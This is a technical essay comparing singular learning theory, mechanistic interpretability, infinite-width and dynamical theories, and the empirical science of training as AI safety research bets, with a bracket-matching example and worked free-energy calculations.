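# The expected value of singular learning theory compared with mechanistic interpretability and other theories of deep learning

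## The four research programs and how to compare them as bets

Four research programs try to explain what neural networks learn and why: singular learning theory, mechanistic interpretability, infinite-width and dynamical theories, and the empirical science of training. They share some researchers and some AI safety funding. A funder or student who chooses among them is making a bet, because nobody yet knows which will succeed or how soon.

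A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match a set of training examples. Training means changing the parameters to reduce the loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to them, each meant to lower the loss on a small batch of those examples. Generalization is how well the network performs on inputs outside the training examples.

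Two networks with equally low training loss can compute their answers in different ways and so generalize differently, but the difference appears only when the inputs change. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues therefore argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that testing alone cannot assure the safety of widely used, generally capable systems.

### A running example: matching brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, produced this situation on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as valid or invalid. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols and uses parts called attention heads to carry information from one position to another. The million training strings fit two rules equally well. Under Nested, a string is valid if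 it has as many closing as opening parentheses and if, reading from the left, the closers never outnumber the openers. Under Equal-Count, only the totals matter. Strings such as "))((" are valid only under Equal-Count, and Li and colleagues kept all of them out of training.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the familiar type of string, so accuracy could not be used to tell which rule each network had learned. On the withheld type, the networks fell into clusters. Some followed Nested, others followed Equal-Count, and a small third group used only the first symbol.

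### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive to produce the posterior. SLT is about which of the many settings that fit the data the posterior favors. It focuses on the geometry of the loss, meaning how the loss rises or stays flat as the parameters move away from a solution.

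The main measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ), which describes how tightly the data constrain the parameters near a trained solution. As a small tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly like ε raised to the power λ. A solution with a low λ counts as simpler because more of this volume remains. Each halving of the tolerance requires λ more bits of precision in the parameters.

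In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives an example that requires only counting. Suppose a model has ten parameters and its loss near a solution is the sum of their squares. Every parameter affects the loss, and λ is 10/2, or 5. If the loss includes only eight of the squares, the other two parameters can change without affecting it, and λ drops to 4. Real networks have more complicated losses. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) notes that a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds a quarter to λ, while a square adds a half. The LLC is therefore a weighted count of constrained directions.

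For the bracket task, an SLT report would describe two regions of parameter space, one for each rule, and give an LLC for each. The free-energy formula trades loss against complexity. Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, only complexity separates them, and the posterior puts more weight on the rule with the lower LLC. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this to steer training. They measured how each training string affects the LLC of each solution, then added strings that are properly nested except for an extra pair of closers at the end. Both rules reject such strings. The LLC rose at the Nested solutions and hardly changed at the Equal-Count ones, and all 100 networks trained from scratch on the new data learned Equal-Count. Their average accuracy on the withheld strings, scored by the Nested rule, was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for networks trained on the original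 data.

Steering the other way raised that average to 0.497. Wang and Murfet had chosen strings that should have raised the LLC of Equal-Count, but the LLC fell at every solution, and it fell most at Nested. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that LLC differences matter than to the claim that researchers can predict how a change of data will affect those differences.

SLT's promised safety benefit follows from this example. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) proposes using SLT to predict how a trained model will generalize and to choose training data so that the model learns the intended solution. The danger is that a model will learn a simple, misaligned solution instead of a complicated, aligned one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the posterior can favor the simpler solution for a while even when its loss is higher. The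 theory describes Bayesian updating, but engineers train with SGD. Wang and Murfet call the match between the two a hypothesis with some evidence.

### Mechanistic interpretability

An LLC can show that two solutions differ in complexity, but not what either one computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a finished network produces its behavior. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge an explanation of the mechanism by whether it lets people predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal, such as changing that behavior. Researchers usually break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses.

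Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this position is inside a nested list". A circuit is a set of network components and their connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. They hope that each feature will have one meaning.

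*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes how a two-layer transformer could match brackets. The first layer averages over the preceding symbols to calculate the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The second layer then finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found something similar in a network that nobody had programmed. They trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, which left few connections to trace. One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit for this task had 7 nodes and 4 connections. It detected opening brackets, averaged the detections over the text so far, and output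 two closing brackets if the average passed a threshold. Longer text dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause the network to misjudge the nesting. The prediction was correct, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability.

That forecast about unseen inputs was derived from a mechanism and proved correct, so it meets the program's own standard. But Gao and colleagues needed about a researcher-day for each of the three circuits they examined by hand, and they report difficulty keeping such networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

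In Li and colleagues' bracket networks, the presence of attention heads that tracked violations of proper nesting usually meant that the network would follow Nested on withheld strings. Yet when they disabled some of these heads, the network followed Nested more closely, so those heads were a sign of the rule even though they worked against it. Such a sign may be enough for someone who only wants a warning, but editing the behavior requires knowing what causes it.

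The promised safety benefits are monitoring a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying its internal mechanisms, and predicting how it will act in new situations. All three start from an existing network.

### Infinite-width and dynamical theories

Dynamical theory tries to explain how the bracket circuit formed by following how parameters and representations change at each step of training. Infinite-width theory simplifies the equations by treating the network's layers as infinitely wide, much as a physicist derives the gas law for an infinite number of particles and then applies it to a real balloon. Both study idealized versions of training for which the equations can be solved. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups them with empirical laws and the study of hyperparameters (the settings, such as step size, that engineers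 choose before training) under the name learning mechanics.

The choice of idealization determines whether the network learns new features. If the starting parameters shrink with width at one rate, the infinitely wide network becomes "lazy", meaning that its outputs change during training but its internal representations hardly do. A lazy network could fit bracket data using the features it started with, but it would never build a depth counter. If the final layer's starting parameters shrink faster with width, the network enters the "rich" regime, in which features do form.

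*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves a theorem similar to the one we would want for brackets. The task is simpler: the network must decide whether a string of any length contains one particular symbol. The network is a transformer with a single attention head followed by a linear output layer. It provably learns the task if training takes one step on the output layer, then one step on the attention, and then trains the output layer to the end. If the attention is trained first, the network fails for at least one choice of symbol. In ordinary training, which updates both layers together, the output layer also changed first. A similar theory for brackets would state the order in which the network learns parts of the task, such as whether it learns to weigh opening brackets against closing ones before it learns which positions to attend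 to.

The same work identifies a failure that a theorist would miss by idealizing the network as having unlimited heads. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, if the attention stays frozen and the size of the output weights is capped, a network cannot learn the task when it has fewer heads than a threshold that grows with the square root of the alphabet's size. Frozen attention is enough when the network has one well-aimed head per symbol.

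The safety benefit here is less direct. Simon and colleagues argue that society will struggle to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. They also argue that a theory of training could give interpretability firmer foundations, for instance by showing when networks divide into separate circuits.

### The empirical science of training

The empirical science of training uses experiments across many training runs to look for regularities that are useful even before anyone can derive them. The best known are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

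On brackets, the report would be a table of tendencies, which Li and colleagues provide. One-layer networks never learned Nested, and two-layer networks leaned toward it more than three-layer networks did. Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, pushed one- and three-layer networks toward Equal-Count but two-layer networks toward Nested. The random starting point also affected which rule a network learned. These findings are hard to reconcile with any account in which one rule is simply simpler than the other. If SLT's account is right, the LLCs of the two rules should shift with depth and weight decay in a matching way, which a laboratory could check.

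The promised safety benefit is the ability to forecast from small training runs what a large one will produce. So far, the forecasts are best for overall loss. Hoogland observes that predicting any particular capability is much harder and noisier, but safety decisions usually depend on particular capabilities.

Empirical work on deep learning overlaps with dynamical theory. Experimenters found that in one common form of gradient descent, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises until it reaches 2 divided by the step size, then hovers there. Theorists later explained why it hovers, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks. The two programs are still different bets, because a measured law remains useful in practice even if no one ever derives it.

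### Expected value, total and marginal

The expected value of a research bet is the probability that it succeeds, times the chance that success arrives in time, times the value of success:

EV = P(success) × P(in time, given success) × V

"In time" means before the decisions the research should inform, such as whether to train or release a system whose failure would be irreversible. V is the improvement over what would have happened without the program, minus any harm the program does, such as helping developers build dangerous systems sooner.

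Most general objections to these programs concern a single factor of the formula. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to their own program. Alignment may not require an understanding of internal structure, which would make V small, or such an understanding may be out of reach, which would make P(success) small. Simon and colleagues address an objection about timing, that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight needs a theory humans can read. The first point is a better defense of work that produces results soon than of a theory that needs a decade, which is roughly the horizon Simon and colleagues give for their own list of open problems.

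A funder rarely decides whether a whole program should exist. The usual decision is where the next researcher or dollar should go, and for that the relevant quantity is the marginal value, the difference between the program's expected value with the addition and without it. Total and marginal value can point in opposite directions. Imagine a large program with a 40% chance of timely success and a small one with a 5% chance, where success is worth 100 units in either case. The large program is worth eight times as much. But if one more researcher raises its chance by only 0.02 percentage points, and would raise the small program's by 0.1, the researcher adds five times as much value in the small one. (The numbers are invented.)

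Small programs are not always the better bet in such comparisons. Good first projects may run out quickly, and a program may need a minimum number of people before it produces results. A program may also be small because informed people looked at it and decided not to join.

### Partial and full success

A research program partially succeeds if it produces a better tool, such as a detector that flags a bad mechanism in a trained network or a method for picking training data. It fully succeeds if it justifies confident predictions, before training, about how the network will behave in conditions unlike its training examples. For the bracket task, partial success would be a test to determine which rule a trained network follows. Full success would be the ability to predict from the data, architecture and settings that the network will learn Nested.

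Each outcome has its own probability, timing and value, so the formula becomes a sum of two terms. In the first term, "partial" must mean partial success only, or the calculation counts some futures twice.

Murfet told Filan that the LLC makes sense as a measure of how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whether or not SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. SLT could therefore yield a useful instrument even if its boldest hypothesis fails, but full success through the theory requires that hypothesis or a replacement. Mechanistic interpretability is divided in the same way. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that wants a complete explanatory science and a pragmatic camp that wants targeted interventions. Even a complete account of a finished network comes after training, so giving confidence beforehand would also require a theory of which circuits will form.

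### Five points of comparison

The factors in the formula are hard to estimate directly. Five narrower questions are easier to connect with evidence.

| Point of comparison | What it asks | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Can the program deliver a better tool, or confidence before training? | Theorems; experiments on small networks with known answers; measurements on language models |
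| Time to usefulness | How soon could developers act on its results? | Practical tests against simpler methods; growth in the size of network that the methods can handle; published forecasts |
| Dependence on asymptotics | How much rests on results that become exact only in a limit, such as infinite data or width? | The assumptions of the theorems; checks of their predictions on finite networks |
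| Talent | Whom does the program need, and how scarce are they? | Records of money and staff; the background that the work requires |
| Complementarity | Does progress in one program raise the value of another? | Studies that apply two programs' methods to the same network; published judgments |

A theory that depends on asymptotics can still be useful. Infinite-width theory produced a rule for tuning settings on a small network and carrying them over to a large one. The rule works on real networks, although Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the limiting argument does not fully explain why. The LLC is also a limiting quantity, since its definition lets the tolerance ε go to zero, while any estimate uses a finite ε. The strength of the bet depends on whether someone has checked the finite case.

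Researchers' skills affect a program's marginal value more than its total value. Simon and colleagues ask newcomers for undergraduate mathematics and familiarity with deep learning. SLT's core proofs rest on algebraic geometry, which was Murfet's field before he turned to neural networks, although running an LLC estimate requires much less mathematics. An additional geometer and an additional engineer may therefore contribute most to different programs, so one ranking need not suit both.

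The expected values of the programs also don't simply add, because the programs can complement each other. Ji and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to a wiring diagram and SLT to a survey of the terrain around the parameters. Researchers assemble the diagrams by hand, for one task and one stage of training at a time, and the result depends on which interventions they choose. LLC measurements can run automatically on every component and every saved stage of training, but they can't identify the computation behind a change in the geometry. If the two kinds of measurement agree, interpretability researchers could use LLC measurements to decide when and where to look for a new mechanism, and funding either program would increase the value of funding the other.

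## What the theorems prove and which limits they rely on

SLT uses Watanabe's expansion of the free energy to predict which of two solutions a network will learn. The expansion is a theorem about Bayesian learning as the amount of data goes to infinity. In practice, engineers train networks with SGD on a fixed amount of data, so the prediction can fail because the dataset is too small or because SGD behaves differently from Bayesian learning. The other approaches also rely on idealizations, some of which are easier to check.

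### The free-energy expansion

Suppose that a model with parameters w has n training examples. Its loss L_n(w) is the average, over those examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. (All logarithms here are natural.) The prior φ(w) is the distribution over parameters before any data arrive. The free energy of a region W of parameter space is

F_n(W) = −log ∫_W exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

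The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F_n), so the posterior favors the region with the lowest free energy. Watanabe proved that, as n grows,

F_n(W) = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

L is the loss at the best parameter setting in the region, and λ is the LLC there. The multiplicity m is a whole number that determines a smaller correction term. O(1) covers everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the prior's influence. Most applications keep only the first two terms, F ≈ nL + λ log n.

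*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the formal definition of λ. It starts from a function K(w), the average amount by which the loss at w exceeds the lowest possible loss. A theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees new coordinates in which K is locally a product of powers, u₁^k₁ u₂^k₂ and so on, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ and so on. λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/k among the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates with that value.

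A model with K(u,v) = (u + v)² has two parameters, but only their sum affects K. In the coordinates s = u + v and t = v, K is s² and the change of coordinates preserves volume, so λ = (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. Measuring volume directly gives the same answer. Inside a square of fixed size, the settings with K below ε form a strip around the line u + v = 0, whose width is proportional to the square root of ε. For K = u² + v², they form a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. The function K = u²v² is zero on two lines that cross at the origin. There λ is 1/2 again, but both coordinates give this value, so m is 2.

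For the theorem, Kurumadani assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, that the loss is analytic (equal near each solution to a convergent power series), and that the prior is confined to a bounded region and positive at every solution. Watanabe's theory has versions with weaker conditions, but analyticity remains a problem because ReLU, a common activation function, has a kink.

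Calculating λ for a given network is hard. Mathematicians have exact values for a few families, including deep linear networks, and Kurumadani proves an upper bound for a wider class of networks with one hidden layer. Consider a network with one input, one output and ten hidden units that use the smooth activation function tanh, and suppose the true function is zero. The series for tanh contains the powers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on of x. To find the bound, add these powers in order until the sum reaches 10, the number of input weights, and count how many were used. The first three add up to 9, and the remaining 1 is one-seventh of the next power, 7. The count of 22/7 is the bound on 2λ, so λ is at most 11/7, or about 1.6. The network has 20 weights, so the usual rule of half a unit per parameter would give 10.

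The bound matches the exact values in the literature for one input but can be too high for more. For a transformer, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling, which introduces other errors.

### A switch between two solutions

Suppose that solution A has loss 0.10 and λ = 50, while solution B has loss 0.09 and λ = 150. B fits better, and A is simpler. With the two-term formula,

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 100 log n

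At n = 10,000, the free energy is about 1,461 for A and 2,282 for B, so the posterior overwhelmingly favors A. The two free energies are equal near n = 117,000. At n = 1,000,000, the free energy is about 100,691 for A and 92,072 for B, so the posterior overwhelmingly favors B. Only 1,000 examples past the crossing point, the odds for B are about 9,000 to one. SLT researchers call such an abrupt switch a phase transition, and hope to find the same kind of switch in the training of real networks.

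If the O(1) terms, which the two-term formula omits, add 500 to the free energy of B, the crossing point moves to about 170,500 examples. A forecast from L and λ alone would then be wrong by more than 50,000 examples, even though the theorem still holds.

A constant of 500 is plausible. The difference of 100 in λ corresponds to 200 additional directions in which the loss rises quadratically. The constant is then 2.5 per direction, which a prior about 12 times as wide in each direction could produce. The λ log n term contributes about 5.8 per direction at n = 117,000. The constant and the λ log n term both grow with the number of constrained directions, so more data helps only through log n. Even a trillion examples would raise the 5.8 only to 13.8.

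### Whether a low λ explains generalization

The best-known criticism of SLT is that it does not explain why neural networks generalize. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) begins by noting that a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will probably predict new points badly, while a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits will predict well. The network could also have fitted randomly labeled images, so it can express many bad solutions, but something makes it find good ones.

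According to SLT, the posterior concentrates where λ is low, and a low λ means a simple function. Skalse accepts the claim about the posterior but denies that a low λ implies a simple function. Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. The constant coefficient is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two parameters, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Given the single data point (1, 1), the constant function 1 seems a more sensible guess than x⁴, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because its parameters can vary in more directions without changing the function.

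The example does not quite work. If the data determine the whole polynomial, each coefficient adds exactly 1/2 to λ, whether it is zero or one and regardless of how many parameters are multiplied to produce it. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2, though their multiplicities differ in a way that favors the constant. Murfet, replying to Skalse, was unsure which function had the lower λ but granted that some model would behave as Skalse wanted. One such model is f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴. Near x⁴, where a = b = 0, the loss rises as the sixth power of b, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near the constant function 1, where a = 1 and b = −1, λ = 1. A Bayesian learner with this model would lean toward x⁴, the more complicated function, so Skalse's general point stands.

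Murfet answers that λ measures how much more information it takes to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, which is different from the length of the shortest program for a function. This is a coherent notion of complexity, but predicting whether a network will learn the intended rule also requires knowing whether intended rules have a low λ in that network.

Skalse argues more generally that the bias of a Bayesian learner depends on its prior and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting, and that SLT abstracts away from both. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ is calculated from the true distribution, the prior and this map. Forré also pointed to Watanabe's theorem on generalization, by which the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured as the prediction's distance from the true distribution,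 approaches λ/n.

Forré is right about the definition, but the theorem takes λ as given and doesn't show why λ should be small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse's own explanation is that a neural network's parameter-function map sends exponentially more parameter settings to simple functions than to complicated ones. To fill the gap, this explanation would have to be combined with SLT or replace it.

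The λ/n theorem also shows that the solution the posterior favors need not be the one that predicts best. If the theorem's rate applies within each region of the worked example, the expected loss on new data is about 0.10 + 50/n for A and 0.09 + 150/n for B. B then predicts better once n exceeds 10,000, but the posterior still favors A, the simpler solution, until n reaches about 117,000.

Skalse also objects to SLT's reliance on infinite data, because classical learning theory already shows that any well-behaved learner generalizes given enough data. The puzzle is how learners generalize from small amounts of data. The claim that the posterior concentrates where flat valleys cross also depends on infinite data and an analytic loss. Skalse describes a non-analytic, two-parameter loss on which a random walk spends little time near the crossing. Skalse still expects SLT to help with abrupt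 changes during training, which is a narrower and more plausible use.

### Error terms in networks with many parameters

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, accepts the Bayesian picture but doubts that Watanabe's expansion describes real networks. Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives two reasons. First, the expansion holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, and in the worst case it requires an amount of data exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Second, it requires exact singularities, which almost any small disturbance of the loss destroys.

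A small change to the earlier example illustrates the second reason. Let K = (u + v)² + 0.000001v². The loss now rises in both directions, so λ is 1. But if the parameters are confined to values of about one, the extra term hardly matters until n reaches about a million, and until then the volume shrinks as though λ were 1/2. With 100,000 examples, the exact limit therefore gives the wrong number, so a measurement at the right scale would be more useful.

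Vaintrob concedes that worst cases prove little, since many approximations in physics work far outside the range that their proofs cover. The objection therefore rests on two other cases. One is a network that learns modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). A theory for very wide networks predicts that each neuron's weights are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and experiments support this. The main part of the free energy then depends on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, and no single singular point controls it. Its coefficient is also irrational, whereas λ must be rational.

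The other case is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives a clear answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, the hundredth value is only about 0.5% larger than the next, so there is no clear gap between values to keep and values to drop. Vaintrob reports that the SLT prediction fails here even to first order, but only sketches the calculation. The modular addition case is better evidence because it includes an experiment.

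In the comments on Chan's *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), Kaarel Hänni, who works with Vaintrob, objected that SLT studies the limit of infinite data, the opposite of the overparametrized case, where a network has far more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Murfet denied that SLT is a theory of infinite data, and said that most of its mathematical work relates the loss on a finite sample to the average loss over all possible data. Murfet compared the expansion in n to others that physicists use all the time, and said that only experiments can show where it is accurate. Murfet agreed that at any particular n the lower-order terms might be the larger ones.

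Hänni replied that they probably are, guessing that networks start to generalize correctly at a smaller n than the one at which λ log n overtakes the terms SLT treats as minor. Hänni was confident of this for very wide networks and less so for mildly overparametrized ones, and added that theorists can also settle such questions by working out cases.

This disagreement is about a number, and the constant of 500 in the worked example is a small instance of it. It matters much more for SLT's full success than for its partial success. Vaintrob praises much of the experimental work done under the name of SLT and argues that it measures ordinary quantities from statistical physics, which remain meaningful when no singularity is nearby. Murfet said in the same exchange that SLT shows how very large models can generalize well under Bayesian learning, but that this does not explain why they actually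 do.

### From the Bayesian posterior to SGD

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian updating, because it takes too much computation. Theorists usually relate Bayesian learning to gradient descent through Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. If the noise has the right size and is the same in all directions, the parameters eventually visit each region in proportion to its probability under a tempered posterior, in which each example counts for more or less than it would under Bayes' rule.

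SGD has noise too, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives three conditions that this noise must meet to have the same effect. The steps must be small, the batch must be a small part of the data set, and the pattern of the noise must change slowly as the parameters move. Even then, the noise is usually stronger in some directions than in others, and the standard result requires it to be equal in all directions.

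Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, drop the picture of ordinary random motion. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Late in training, network weights often move more slowly than that, so Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with λ describing the shape of the pores. They derive a long-run distribution over the weights,

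p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

Here γ is a friction constant, ξ is the scale at which one observes the motion, and d is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the space available to it. Raising this distribution to a suitable power and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. SGD therefore samples something like the posterior, reweighted by how accessible each region is.

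The derivation assumes large batches, a diffusion rate that a single number can describe, and training that settles into a steady state. It covers plain SGD but not Adam, the adaptive method commonly used for language models. The result holds only within a region where λ is nearly constant, so it does not provide the comparison between two regions with different λ that the worked example needs.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared regions by experiment. They trained many small networks on an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, grouped the solutions into clusters, and counted how often SGD and an approximate Bayesian sampler ended in each. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did. After the correction, the two distributions almost coincided, with a divergence of 0.009 on a scale where zero means identical. However, they chose ξ by checking which value made the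 theoretical distribution fit the SGD runs, so this experiment on a toy problem is only a weak test of the theory's predictions.

They also tracked how weights move in three small language models and three image networks, and a power law fitted the movement closely in all six. As the theory predicts, d did not exceed λ. But they calculated d by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, so this result only shows that the exponent was at most one half, meaning that the weights moved no faster than in ordinary diffusion. For the image networks the exponent was 0.004 or less, so a millionfold increase in training time would move the weights at most about 6% farther. The experiments therefore support slow diffusion much more strongly than they support the claim that λ controls its speed.

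Even if Langevin dynamics describes SGD well, it may take too long to reach its long-run distribution. In the worked example, the posterior favors B after 117,000 examples, but a network that starts near A may have to pass through higher loss to reach B. Physicists estimate such waiting times with the Eyring–Kramers formula, in which the time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. Doubling that ratio from 10 to 20 makes the wait about 22,000 times as long. The classical formula assumes that each solution sits at the bottom of a well that curves upward in every direction, which is false for neural networks. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) covers wells with flat or singular bottoms and so connects SLT's equilibrium quantities to a transition time. Its result is for Langevin dynamics with parameters that wrap around like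 angles, which still differs from SGD on a transformer.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) takes a different limit, in which the data set stays fixed and the learning rate shrinks. It studies how the singularities of the loss on that data set affect movement among solutions that fit the data perfectly. This limit is closer to what engineers do than letting n grow. However, large language models don't fit their data perfectly, and it is an open question whether a similar account covers solutions that fit almost perfectly.

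Bayesian learning succeeds on at least one task where SGD fails. Hänni and Vaintrob proved that, with a suitable prior, a Bayesian neural network needs only a modest amount of data to learn any function that a small circuit can compute, however many spare parameters the network has. In the discussion of Hänni's talk, *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, both confirmed that this includes the xor of 1,000 bits, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, and that gradient descent cannot learn this function. Knowing only some of the bits gives no information about the answer, so gradient descent has no partial progress to build on. In practice, ordinary training succeeds if the network must also output intermediate results, such as the xor of each pair of bits.

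Skalse does not count the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD against SLT, because in experiments gradient descent usually finds much the same functions as Bayesian sampling. Murfet considers the gap larger than Skalse does but expects it to narrow. The xor case fits both views, because two methods can agree on most tasks but differ completely on one that can't be learned in intermediate steps. For safety, it matters whether the behaviors people worry about can be learned in stages, which we can't determine from a theorem about the posterior.

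### Kernel and mean-field limits

SLT fixes the number of parameters and lets the amount of data grow, while infinite-width theory does the reverse. Hänni's objection to SLT is therefore strongest where infinite-width theory is most accurate. Real networks are in neither limit. Simon and colleagues note that engineers train models at widths far smaller than the number of training examples, though these models still have an enormous number of parameters.

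The two main infinite-width limits differ in how they scale the network's output, which is the sum of contributions from N hidden neurons multiplied by either 1/√N or 1/N. With 1/√N, a small coordinated change of size δ in every neuron changes the output by N × δ/√N, or √N × δ, so each neuron needs to move only about 1/√N to change the output by about one. That movement is 0.01 with 10,000 neurons and vanishes as N grows. With 1/N, each neuron must move by about one for the same change in output, however wide the network is.

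The 1/√N scaling produces the lazy regime and leads to the neural tangent kernel. Since the parameters barely move, the network's output is almost a linear function of them throughout training. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs x and x′ by the overlap of their gradients at the start of training:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Training a lazy network on squared error is equivalent to a form of linear regression with fixed features, which theorists can solve exactly. They can predict the average error on new data and explain how the architecture favors some functions over others. Because a lazy network learns no new features, the theory often predicts that it needs much more data than real networks do. The theory may still describe some stages of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, in which engineers adjust a language model that has already learned its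 features, stays close to this linear regime.

The 1/N scaling produces the rich regime, in which features change during training, and leads to mean-field theory, which tracks how the distribution of the neurons' weights evolves. For some years the theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Later work extended it to deep networks and produced maximal-update parameterization, the rule for transferring hyperparameters from small networks to large ones.

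Finite networks show the same split. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to match the outputs of a network with three. When the output is scaled by a small multiplier, the neurons' weights grow and align with the three target directions. When the multiplier is 300 times as large, the weights hardly change, though the loss still falls. The limits thus describe two modes of training that occur in finite networks, and an engineer can measure which mode a network is in.

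Vaintrob's *generalization and infinite width* (2026) explains a theorem, proved with Hänni, about learning in the infinite-width limit. A Bayesian network of moderate width can learn a function of d binary inputs from a moderate amount of data if and only if the infinitely wide mean-field network can, where "moderate" means at most some fixed power of d. Under the 1/√N scaling, by contrast, the infinitely wide network generalizes poorly, and some functions require an exponential amount of data.

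Vaintrob explains how interchangeable neurons can still carry out a structured computation at infinite width. Each neuron takes on one of a finite number of roles, and the weight between two neurons depends on their roles. The number of roles depends on the data, not the width. In a network for the bracket task, one role could be to count opening brackets and another to compare counts.

However, a fixed power can be very large. With 100 inputs, the tenth power is 10²⁰ examples. The bounds get much worse as networks get deeper, and the proof assumes bounded activation functions and uniformly random binary inputs. The theorem also concerns Bayesian learning, so like SLT, this part of infinite-width theory doesn't directly describe training by SGD. Other mean-field results do describe gradient descent directly.

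There is also more than one way to take the limit of large depth. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running total. Scaling each correction by 1/depth makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while scaling by 1/√depth makes it wander randomly. The two limits lead to different solutions in transformers, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which is more important to study.

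### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function between them. It can only compute a linear function of its input, but its loss is a nonlinear function of its weights, so it still trains in stages.

With two layers, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and starting weights aligned with the task, training splits into separate problems, one for each pattern in the data. If a pattern has strength s and the network has so far learned an amount a of it, then in suitable units of time

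da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The rate starts low because a is small, then rises, then falls as a approaches s. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. The strong pattern is almost fully learned before the weak one becomes noticeable. The loss falls in steps separated by plateaus, and these steps resemble the stages that researchers in developmental interpretability look for in real networks.

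The equation involves no Bayesian assumption and gives the time of each step as well as the order. Mathematicians also know λ exactly for deep linear networks, so a researcher can compare the two theories on the same model by checking whether λ rises when the equation predicts that the network has learned a new pattern. Agreement would not automatically carry over to transformers, because a deep linear network cannot learn a rule such as Nested.

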